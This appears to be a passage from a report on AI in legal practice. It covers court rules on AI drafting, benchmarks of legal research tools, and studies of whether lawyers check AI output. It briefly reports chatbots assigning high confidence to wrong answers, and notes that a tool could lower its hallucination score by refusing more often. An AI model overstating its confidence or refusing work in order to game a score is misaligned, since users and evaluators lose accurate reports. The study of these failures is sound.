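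Leaving disclosure as a suggestion is easier to defend when a judge uses AI to put dates in order than when a judge uses it to draft findings. The parties have a strong interest in knowing that AI drafted the findings, because they are the most likely to notice an invented fact. If Wingate's first order had disclosed that a clerk drafted it with Perplexity, the state's lawyers would have had a reason to check every citation in it, including *Cousins*.

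Wingate and Neals each made stricter rules for their own staff. Neals banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders, put the ban in writing and added several levels of review. Wingate did not ban AI, but he required printed copies of cited cases and an independent review of every draft by a second clerk before he sees it.

The printed copies are the most useful of these measures because a missing printout is hard to overlook. Goldberg Segalla had both a ban and several reviewers, and false citations still reached the court. Printed cases would not have exposed the wrong plaintiffs or the invented phrases attributed to the statute, though. To catch those errors, Wingate's staff would also need to attach the complaint, the statute and any declarations, and the second clerk would need to compare the draft with them.

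Quebec's 2026 guidelines bar judges from using AI for their reasoning and for drafting the reasons for a decision. That rule would have prohibited the way Wingate's clerk used Perplexity, whatever checks came afterwards. A good argument for the rule is that many judges discover a conclusion is unsound by writing out the reasons for it. A judge who starts from a fluent draft may only check whether it sounds right. But drafting is where AI could save the most time, and a court would struggle to detect a judge who broke the rule.

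The Fifth Circuit has shown some concern about appearances even where no one has alleged an error. In February 2026, Judge Edith Jones commented on a district judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI as an adjunct in a Texas election law case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes her repeating Grassley's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". She also worried that the public might think judges were outsourcing their work. Comments like this could backfire, because other judges may conclude that it is safer not to be as open about their methods as he was.

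### What courts could gain

Judges have reasons to want help. Wingate told the Administrative Office that he manages a very busy docket, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit removed him from a lawsuit against the electricity company Entergy because he was taking too long to rule, according to Law360. The court has now taken cases from him for carelessness as well. Delay hurts people waiting for a ruling whether or not the eventual order is accurate, so a fair assessment of AI in courts has to count the time it saves as well as the errors it adds.

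How much time AI saves a judge depends on the task. A judge who has read the filings can check a chronology or a summary of the arguments fairly quickly. Checking an unfamiliar line of cases takes almost as long as researching it. Judges could also use automated tools to look up the citations in the parties' briefs, which would help them catch errors without using AI to help decide the case.

Supporters also hope for more consistent rulings. For example, lawyers who filed false citations in similar circumstances have paid very different penalties. A tool that showed judges how others had ruled in comparable cases might narrow the gap, but it could also spread its own mistakes. Two judges who misread a precedent independently will often misread it in different ways, and an appeal court can see the conflict. If hundreds of judges use the same tool, they may all make the same error, and their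 agreement will make it look like settled law.

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with construction disputes argued entirely on documents. The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts the whole decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs.

This differs from the Mississippi case in important ways. The parties know about the AI and agree to it, while Mississippi's lawyers learned about Perplexity three months after the order. The disputes are narrow, and human review is a fixed stage that nobody can skip by posting the wrong draft. But courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award because of a mistake, so an error the human reviewer misses is likely to stay.

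Much therefore depends on what the arbitrator does before signing. Scott's signature was on the order that kept Payne in prison, and Mason's was on the brief that cited *Mack*. An arbitrator who reads only the AI's proposal will find it hard to notice a document the system overlooked. Reading the parties' documents first would take longer and give up some of the savings, but the arbitrator could then form a view independent of the draft.

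## Tests of legal research tools: how often the answers are wrong

How much a lawyer, clerk or arbitrator needs to check depends partly on how often the tool is wrong. To measure that, researchers ask a tool a fixed set of questions and grade every answer. They can then calculate an error rate, which case counts don't allow because they leave out the total number of answers. Published error rates range from about 4% of answers to almost half, depending on the tool, the questions and what the graders count as an error.

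### The Stanford-led test of 2024

The 17% to 33% range that UNC Law Library quoted in June 2026 dates from spring 2024. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked three commercial tools with retrieval 202 legal questions. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched large collections of cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searched only how-to guides from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same questions without a database. The figures look newer than they are because a journal published the study in 2025.

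The vendors had promised a lot. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Eighty of the questions were general, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned points on which courts disagree or the law has changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions before the test, so they could not later drop the ones the tools answered well.

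The researchers graded every answer by hand, first for whether it was correct and then for whether its sources supported it. For example, if the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, counts as a hallucination even though the answer is right. "Yes" with no source counts as incomplete, as does a refusal to answer. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85% of them.

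| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| GPT-4, no database | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

The GPT-4 figures come from *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, an earlier version of the paper, and the last column is calculated from the other three. Lexis+ AI was clearly better than GPT-4. Westlaw's advantage over GPT-4 came mostly from leaving more questions without a full answer, and it almost disappears in the last column. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but only because 62% of its answers were incomplete.

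Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer contains more statements that can be wrong, and one wrong statement is enough for the answer to count as a hallucination.

Checking that the cited case exists would not have caught many of the errors. One Westlaw answer gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided in *Robers v. United States*. According to another, Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. In a lawsuit over the online game Second Life, Westlaw's tool presented an announcement by the defendant as the court's ruling. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case by a different judge.

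Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool suppressed citations to cases that Westlaw's citator had marked as bad law. If so, a safety feature removed the citation that would have led a cite-checker to the error.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and not Westlaw's main AI tool. The company objected that the product was not intended for this use, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the other tool. The objection was fair, and once Thomson Reuters granted access, the researchers ran the questions again in late May. LawSites' *In Redo of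 Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Westlaw's tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters then responded in a post, which Practice Source republished, that the tool was approximately 90% accurate in internal testing, "based on how our customers use it". The Stanford-led team had found 42%. The questions may explain part of the gap, since the researchers chose hard ones and wrote that their rate was not an estimate for everyday use. Thomson Reuters knows best what its customers ask, but it also has the strongest reason to report a good number, so its figure is weak evidence until outsiders can repeat the test.

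LexisNexis objected that the researchers had defined hallucination too broadly, and said its own analysis showed a much lower rate. Its promise covered only linked citations, which lead the user to a real document. Magesh and colleagues answered that by this standard a tool could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still be "hallucination-free". Their definition is more useful for litigation, because courts also sanction lawyers who cite real cases for claims those cases do not support.

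The company's other objection, that it had already released a newer version, has become stronger with time. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study does not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. UNC Law Library still reported the study's rates in the present tense in 2026. It also cited *United States v. Farris*, which involved a Westlaw product, but a rate cannot be calculated from one case.

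### Eight retrieval systems in 2026

A newer test from the University of Luxembourg, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026), examined eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, all research set-ups rather than commercial products. Each combined one of two search methods, BM25 or E5, with one of four language models. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5 compares their meaning. The newest model, GPT-5, was already a year old when the paper appeared, and the others were GPT-4 and the smaller, freely available Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B.

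The main test had 317 questions with answers that experts had validated. Of these, 149 were in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 were in French about a national civil code. The researchers split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. They reported the share of claims that were hallucinated and the share of answers with at least one such claim.

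| System | GDPR: claims | GDPR: answers | Civil code: claims | Civil code: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| BM25 + Llama | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
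| E5 + Llama | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

The two rates in the first row describe the same answers. The 1.5% is the share of claims that were unsupported, and the 20.1% is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim. Suppose a tool writes ten answers with 20 claims each, and three of the 200 claims are unsupported. The claim rate is 1.5%. The answer rate is 30% if the three claims are in different answers and 10% if they are all in one. BM25 with GPT-5 made about 18 claims per GDPR answer. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 24% of answers that long would contain at least one unsupported claim, which is close to the measured 20.1%.

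A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 98.5% accuracy for a system that makes an error in one of every five answers. A lawyer who takes a single sentence from an answer needs the error rate per claim, while one who pastes the whole answer into a brief needs the rate per answer. Of the 30 faulty GDPR answers from that system, 15 contained just one unsupported claim. Such an error is easy to correct but hard to find, because the roughly 17 other claims in the answer are sound.

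The table also shows that buyers can learn little from a model's name alone. GPT-5's answer rate on the GDPR rose from 20% to 36% when only the search method changed.

Das and colleagues repeated the test with 142 new questions by an outside legal expert, leaving out Mixtral. They concluded that the same pattern held, which is only partly true. The Llama systems again did badly. But BM25 with GPT-5, the best system on the civil code in the first test, made errors in 34% of its civil code answers, up from 8% and level with one of the Llama systems. With only 71 new questions on each law, the sampling error on the 34% is about 11 points either way, which is too small to explain the change. GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest error rates on the new questions, at 4% for the GDPR and 8.5% for the civil code, so a lawyer who picked a tool from the first ranking might well have picked the wrong one.

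The tools also gave faulty answers to questions with false premises. One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their safeguards to a public registry, although it has no such requirement. On the expert's 26 GDPR questions of this type, the share of faulty answers ranged from 12% to 54%. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool had handled false-premise questions fairly well in 2024. Lawyers looking for support for a client's position often ask leading questions, and people without lawyers may ask them without realising it.

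The study also gives "strict" rates, which count only contradicted claims. Under the paper's definitions, every contradicted claim is also a hallucinated one, so the strict rate should never exceed the ordinary one. Yet for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary answer rate. The strict rates are best left aside, along with the paper's suggestion that GPT-5 contradicts its sources less often than GPT-4. The paper also leaves expert review of the hallucination labels to future work.

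Comparing these rates with those from 2024 would not show whether tools have improved. The questions in the newer study concern codes and regulations, not the case law that American briefs rely on. The newer study also counts any unsupported statement as a hallucination, whereas Magesh and colleagues classed a correct statement without a source as incomplete.

### Whether the source supports the claim

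Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that most tests check the wrong thing. They say testers should check whether the law justifies each important claim, a property they call legal warrant. The source must exist, support the claim, apply in the relevant jurisdiction, and be in force on the relevant date. It must also have the authority the answer gives it, so a dissent can't be presented as a ruling. Legal warrant also depends on the stage and type of the proceedings.

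Their main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A tool answers yes and cites the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit. The rule is real, current and about appeal deadlines, so the answer would pass many citation checks. But the next part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The mistake does little harm to someone who files early, but a person on day 35 might give up a valid appeal. The reverse mistake is worse, because a person who lost to a private company and relied on a 60-day answer could lose the right to appeal.

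Magesh and colleagues found a similar problem before their main test, in a pilot question about when courts apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws. Lexis+ AI described the standard as current law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that Lexis's citator marked as sound. But the standard came from *Casey*, an older decision that *Reynolds* discussed and that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer could have confirmed that *Reynolds* existed, discussed the standard and was marked as sound, and still filed a false statement of the law.

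The case for testing warrant is therefore strong, although earlier work already did some of this testing. The 2024 graders marked an answer down if its source came from the wrong jurisdiction or a court had overruled it. Inapplicable authority contributed to 38% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI and 23% of those by Westlaw's tool. Taranukhin and Shwartz add a way to record these faults separately, so a buyer could see if a tool is good at finding real cases but bad at deadlines.

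They also want testers to grade how a tool responds when the law or the facts are unclear. A good answer to the appeal question would ask who the other party was, or give both deadlines and say when each applies. Refusing to answer avoids a false statement but leaves the person without information they need. If testers measure only a simple hallucination rate, a tool can improve its score by refusing more often.

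The obvious objection is the expert time required. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that 250 questions in a narrow field would take 125 to 250 hours, and that hard questions could take longer. Lawyers also disagree about what a case supports, so Taranukhin and Shwartz propose recording the disagreement and penalising a tool only if it presents a contested point as settled, which seems sensible.

There is still little evidence for the method. The researchers' pilot used six questions and 18 answers that they wrote themselves, so it shows how to apply the labels but does not measure how often real tools fail. They accept that their proposal will matter less if the new grades rarely change how tools compare.

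### How lawyers score on the same questions

A tool's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often lawyers are wrong. In its report *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, compared ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with practising lawyers. Large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied 200 US research questions with model answers. The lawyers, who came from another US firm and were experienced in research, had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. Vals AI collected the tools' answers in July 2025, just before GPT-5 came out.

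Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up half of the total score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%. The lawyers who wrote answers scored 69% overall, and the four tools scored between 74% and 78%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, as did the legal products on average. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi on Business Wire. The legal products, which use specialised databases, scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on sources.

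The graders gave each answer up to three points, so an accuracy score of 80% means that a tool earned 80% of the possible points, not that 80% of its answers were right. Out of 100 answers, a tool would score 80% if 80 were perfect and 20 were worthless, or if 40 were perfect and 60 lost one point each for minor mistakes. The first tool would be much riskier for a lawyer to use.

The lawyers scored zero less often than the tools, meaning that they less often gave a completely wrong answer or none at all. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost points partly because they wrote shorter answers that left out parts of the model answer. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, they gave the basic rule without explaining the exceptions and scored 18%, while the tools scored between 80% and 100%. On a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker",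 the lawyers understood that it concerned securities and scored 100%, but some of the tools answered as if it were about real estate.

Some of the report's figures are inconsistent. It says the tools outscored the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers' average margin was nine points where they did better. Those figures would put the tools about 21 points ahead overall, but the totals differ by only five to nine points.

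The choice of participants is a bigger concern. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders are missing. A vendor with a poor score has more reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably make legal AI tools as a group look better than they are. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer but gives no other information about who paid for the work. Blind grading makes favoritism less of a concern, but it does not correct for the missing results.

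Still, the lawyers' answers in the comparison also contained many errors, so it is hard to argue that lawyers should avoid AI research simply because it contains errors. A client who can't afford two weeks of a lawyer's research may get a better answer from a tool.

### Why equal accuracy can be riskier

A tool that is as accurate as the average lawyer can still be less safe to rely on, because a supervisor also needs some sign of which answers are wrong. A junior lawyer who is unsure about a case can say so, or look uncomfortable when a partner asks about it. Suppose a lawyer and a tool each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong. If the lawyer expresses doubt about ten of the wrong answers and only two of the tool's are marked as uncertain, a supervisor who investigates every doubtful answer is left with ten errors from the lawyer and 18 from the tool. These numbers are only an illustration,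 because none of these tests measured how well lawyers or tools signal doubt.

The kind of error also matters, because readers are more likely to question a short memo that leaves out an exception than a full page that cites a real case for a wrong proposition. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the 2024 test by the researchers who ran it, suggests that such citations may do more harm than invented cases, because users may trust an answer whose sources seem authoritative.

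Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that a run of correct text can make the next error harder to catch, because it builds a lawyer's trust just before a fabrication appears. Checking only the first few paragraphs can therefore give false reassurance. They base this on a much simplified mathematical model with values they chose themselves, and they did not observe any lawyers. The idea is plausible, and spreading a spot check across the whole document takes little extra effort.

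Checking every answer would solve the problem, but it uses up the time the tool saves. Stanford HAI reports that Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing "hard metrics" for it. Checking the output took so much work that the firm found any efficiency gain hard to measure.

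## Experiments with people: whether lawyers and students check AI output

The number of errors that reach a court depends on both the AI tool and the people who check its output. Court cases leave out people who caught the errors in time. Experiments can include them, but the main ones with law students and judges have mostly measured the quality and speed of the work.

### Automation bias before legal AI

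In the 1990s psychologists studied automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, in aircraft cockpits and other settings where people monitor automatic systems. In flight-simulator experiments, people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed problems it did not flag (errors of omission), and some followed its wrong advice when their other instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). A medical review cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security checks, found that wrong computer advice led clinicians into errors of commission. The effect depended partly on how the system presented its advice and how much effort the clinicians put into verifying it.

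A lawyer who files a fabricated case because a chatbot supplied it makes an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to detect. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, gives the example of a draft that leaves out a decision the court is bound to follow. Nothing in the draft shows that the decision is missing, so even a perfect cite-check would miss the error, and a reviewer can find it only by redoing the research.

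### Why the catch rate matters

Williams, who works at a New York appeal court, argues that lawyers need to know how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. He writes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail but not how easy their errors are to detect.

This gap matters because people may check a better tool less. Suppose one tool gets 6% of its answers wrong, but its users have learned to distrust it and catch 90% of the errors. Another gets 1% wrong, but its users have relaxed and catch 30%. Uncaught errors would then make up 0.6% of the first tool's answers and 0.7% of the second's.

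| For every 1,000 answers | Wrong | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with a 6% error rate | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Tool with a 1% error rate | 10 | 3 | 7 |

With the better tool, 0.7% of answers are wrong and uncaught, compared with 0.6% with the worse one. Users of the better tool would have to catch 40% of its errors to match that 0.6%. These numbers are illustrative, and the catch rates are guesses. A firm whose lawyers open every cited case, whichever tool they use, would get the full benefit of the better one.

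A catch rate can also fall even when people check as carefully as before. Suppose 50 of the worse tool's 60 errors are invented cases and ten are misstated holdings. A reader who catches 49 of the invented cases and five of the misstatements has caught 54 of 60 errors, or 90%. If a new version stops inventing cases but still misstates ten holdings, the same reader catches five of ten, or 50%. The new version is slightly safer because five errors get through instead of six, but someone who saw only the drop from 90% to 50% might blame automation bias.

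Researchers could replace the guesses by planting known errors in AI drafts and counting how many of those errors practising lawyers find. Some lawyers would get drafts with many errors and others drafts with few, with the same mix of invented cases and misstated holdings. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, or a lawyer who flagged every citation would get a perfect score. Testing with rare errors would take a lot of reading, since at a 1% error rate 50 lawyers would have to read 100 answers each to encounter about 50 errors in total. If they caught 30% of those, the margin of error would still be about 13 percentage points either way.

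An experiment on checking AI output should also include a group that does the same work without AI. People miss errors without AI too, so researchers can't tell whether AI weakened the checking unless they know how well people check without it. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes four debt-collection cases with defects that should have prevented the court from ruling for the creditor, such as a claim filed too late or missing documents. The researchers estimate that this court may issue many hundreds of erroneous default judgments a year.

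### Planted errors outside the law

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI tool. When the score was too harsh, the gap between the experts' revised marks and the objective rating was 22% larger under the AI label. The work and the scores were identical under both labels, so the AI label itself made the experts more reluctant to correct the mistake.

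The 22% measures how far off the final marks were, and it can't be converted into a share of errors missed. It also applies only to the harsh scores, which Goulas and colleagues analysed separately from the lenient ones. Grading also differs from cite-checking because a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation, whereas an expert who doubts a mark has to rely on judgment.

Looking it up takes effort, though, and that seems to matter a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Feldman fits this pattern. He knew of a library where he could have checked his citations but never went. A firm may struggle to change its lawyers' attitudes to AI, but it can pay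 for a legal database and put the text of each cited case one click away.

Asking a tool to explain its answers is a less reliable remedy. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely even more on a wrong answer, although they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. People rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation, a technique called cognitive forcing. A supervising lawyer could use it by listing the cases she expects to find before she opens an AI draft. This might reveal an authority missing from the draft, but it takes time and works only if she knows the field.

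### Two randomised trials with law students

The first trials of AI in legal work mainly measured speed and quality. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer tools and found larger benefits in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, whose first version came out in March 2025. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan took part. The students completed six legal tasks, including drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with Vincent AI or with OpenAI's o1-preview. Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, uses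 retrieval-augmented generation, while o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The o1-preview model added analytical depth, and Vincent AI did not lead students to submit more hallucinations. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the research, while OpenAI and vLex gave free access but no money.

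The result on hallucinations is encouraging, but it does not establish that the students checked anything, because Schwarcz and colleagues looked only at the finished work. Vincent AI may have given the students few false statements, or many that they found and removed. The difference is unimportant to a client reading the final letter, but it matters a lot for predicting what would happen in a busy office, where lawyers may check less than students who expect to be graded.

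A productivity gain on six assignments also does not show what habits people form. A lawyer who has used a tool for two years without an embarrassing mistake may have stopped opening the cases it cites. To find out, researchers would have to observe the same lawyers for months or years, and ideally measure the share of errors they catch at the start and the end.

A second trial tested whether using AI leaves students with a weaker grasp of the law. Schwarcz and three other Minnesota professors recruited about 100 second- and third-year students and gave them an unfamiliar subject, restrictions that bind later owners of personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the design. The students had 75 minutes to summarize the rule from five sources, and one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both groups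 then worked without AI on a six-question closed-book quiz and a 60-minute memo applying the rule to a client's problem. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the memo with Gemini.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the students who used AI wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, and finished faster. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, these students did not understand the law less well afterwards, and they later wrote better client memos without AI.

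Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, attributes the better memos to a stronger understanding of the legal framework, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. He may be right, but the students could consult their earlier summaries while they wrote, and the AI group had better summaries, so the memos may owe more to good notes than to understanding. The closed-book quiz tests understanding more directly, but with six questions it can detect only a fairly large loss.

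The revision stage comes closer to measuring how people review AI output. Students often improved weak memos, but some made strong memos worse. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Schwarcz, suggests that tiredness, time pressure and too much deference to the tool contributed. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when exhausted or rushed.

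Luck could explain part of this pattern. A student whose first memo scored unusually well, partly through luck, would tend to score lower the next time anyway, and one with an unlucky first score would tend to improve. All the students used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the change would have happened without it. The advice is still sensible, because the Louisiana lawyer's false quotations reached the court through an AI revision that he did not read.

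### Training judges in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran a much larger experiment with practising judges. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 got the tool and a course on how to use it, which covered invented citations and how to verify answers. Another 180 got the tool and a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 got only the general course.

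Judges who took the tailored course used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who had the tool and the general course. Their chat logs also contained more requests to improve or summarise text and fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. A judge who asks for a clearer version of her own paragraph already knows what it should contain, so she can review the result quickly. Such training reduces the checking people have to do, which may be more realistic than telling busy judges to check more carefully.

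Courts with more of these judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved slightly on a scale that used GPT to compare their opinions from before and after the training.

Neither measure counts false citations. An appeal requires a party to notice something wrong and be able to afford a challenge, and a well-written opinion can rely on a case that does not exist. Mehmood and colleagues therefore have good evidence that training changed how judges used the tool, but weaker evidence that the extra rulings were as accurate as the earlier ones.

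### Whether a bad experience makes people check

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students that offers some support for the idea that people check AI citations more often after encountering fabricated ones. The 160 students who had encountered fabricated citations several times scored an average of 4.2 out of 5 for how often they checked AI citations by hand, compared with 2.8 for the 80 who had never encountered one.

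The researchers suggest that students check more after the tool has misled them. It is just as plausible that students who already check more find more fabricated citations. The researchers surveyed each student only once, so their data can't show which came first. A law school could expect students to become more careful after seeing some convincing fakes if the first explanation is right, but the same lesson might change nothing if the second is.

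Knowing the penalty does not seem to be enough to make students check AI output consistently. Almost 82% of the students knew that submitting hallucinated cases could bring contempt proceedings, yet 52.6% said they verified AI output only "sometimes". About 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. These answers are self-reported, and people tend to exaggerate their good habits, so the students may check less than they say. They were also a convenience sample and may not represent Indian law students in general.

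A chatbot's stated confidence may be a poor guide to which answers need checking. John and colleagues tested this by giving three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asking for a confidence score from one to ten with each answer. Meta AI gave a nine or ten to all 19 of its wrong answers, Perplexity to nine of its 14, and ChatGPT to four of its seven. A student who tried to save time by checking only the answers scored below nine would have caught none of Meta AI's errors and fewer than half of Perplexity's and ChatGPT's. The prompt told the chatbots to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definite verdict, which may have pushed the scores up.

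### Which tasks public defenders would delegate

People also decide how much to check when they choose which work to give to AI. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 current and former workers in US public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford one. Most had not used AI professionally. Sixteen were keen to use it on evidence, especially to transcribe and summarise police body-camera footage and recorded phone calls. They saw a smaller role for it in legal research and in rewriting letters in plainer language. They thought it least suited to courtroom work and defence strategy. One pointed out that a lawyer in the middle of an argument can't stop to verify what a tool suggests.

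All 17 wanted a person to verify the output, but full verification is hardest for evidence. Defenders often can't watch all the recordings they receive, and some in Louisiana have as many as 1,000 clients. If nobody would have watched the footage anyway, an AI transcript doesn't replace a human check and may lead the lawyer to something useful. The danger is that a lawyer who would have watched a crucial hour of video reads a summary instead.

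Some defenders described a sensible shortcut of searching the transcript for a keyword and then playing that part of the recording. This catches words that the tool got wrong in the passages the search finds, but it misses passages where the tool misheard the keyword itself. The interviews also record what people intend to do, which may differ from what they actually do. One participant wanted a rule requiring human checks because lawyers short of time would be tempted to accept AI output as it stands.

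*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a software prototype meant to make this kind of review easier. A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial, and the transcript can run to hundreds of pages. The prototype uses a language model to break the transcript into single facts, each linked to a page and line. It then marks which facts an AI summary includes, partly covers or leaves out, and checks the summary's citations. In one example, a summary said that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony mentioned the amount but not life insurance, so the program marked the citation as insufficient.

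The list of missing facts is the most promising part, because an ordinary check of the summary would not reveal them. But a language model also writes the list. If the model misses an important answer in the testimony, both the summary and the list may omit it, and their agreement may reassure the lawyer. A lawyer may also stop reading passages that the program has not highlighted, which would again be automation bias, now toward the checking program.

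Farzi and colleagues demonstrated the prototype on nine public transcripts but did not test it with lawyers, so its effect on checking is unknown. One of the three researchers works for Nextpoint, which supported the research with a gift. The researchers cite an earlier study in which highlighted source text made legal experts trust summaries more and spend less time editing them. These changes are improvements only if the experts still found the mistakes, since someone who misses errors also finishes sooner. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the summaries.

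### Whether juniors will learn to review

Reviewing someone's research takes knowledge, and lawyers have traditionally gained much of it by doing research as juniors. If AI takes over that work, the juniors who become supervisors in ten years may not recognise a bad answer. Even experienced lawyers can miss errors. Several experienced partners did not notice that the citation for *Mack v. Anderson* pointed to the wrong court's reports, and a reader who has never used law reports is even less likely to notice such an error.

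Much of the evidence for this worry is opinion. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that lawyers who habitually delegate routine tasks lose their skill in legal reasoning, but does not measure this. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes a behavioural consultancy's report that dependence on AI is already impairing junior lawyers' judgment. The report relies on interviews with 16 senior leaders of commercial firms, who may not know how well their juniors would have reasoned without AI. The consultancy may also benefit from the report's advice that firms retrain their lawyers' habits.

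The law professors among the public defence interviewees train students in real cases, and they feared that students who rely on AI would get less practice at gathering information, talking to clients and making decisions under pressure. One asked whether the profession would produce a generation that had "lost the ability to think creatively on their own".

Better evidence comes from outside the law. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which fluent AI help made people feel they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. This would be particularly bad for a reviewer, because someone who wrongly feels sure of a subject sees no reason to open the source.

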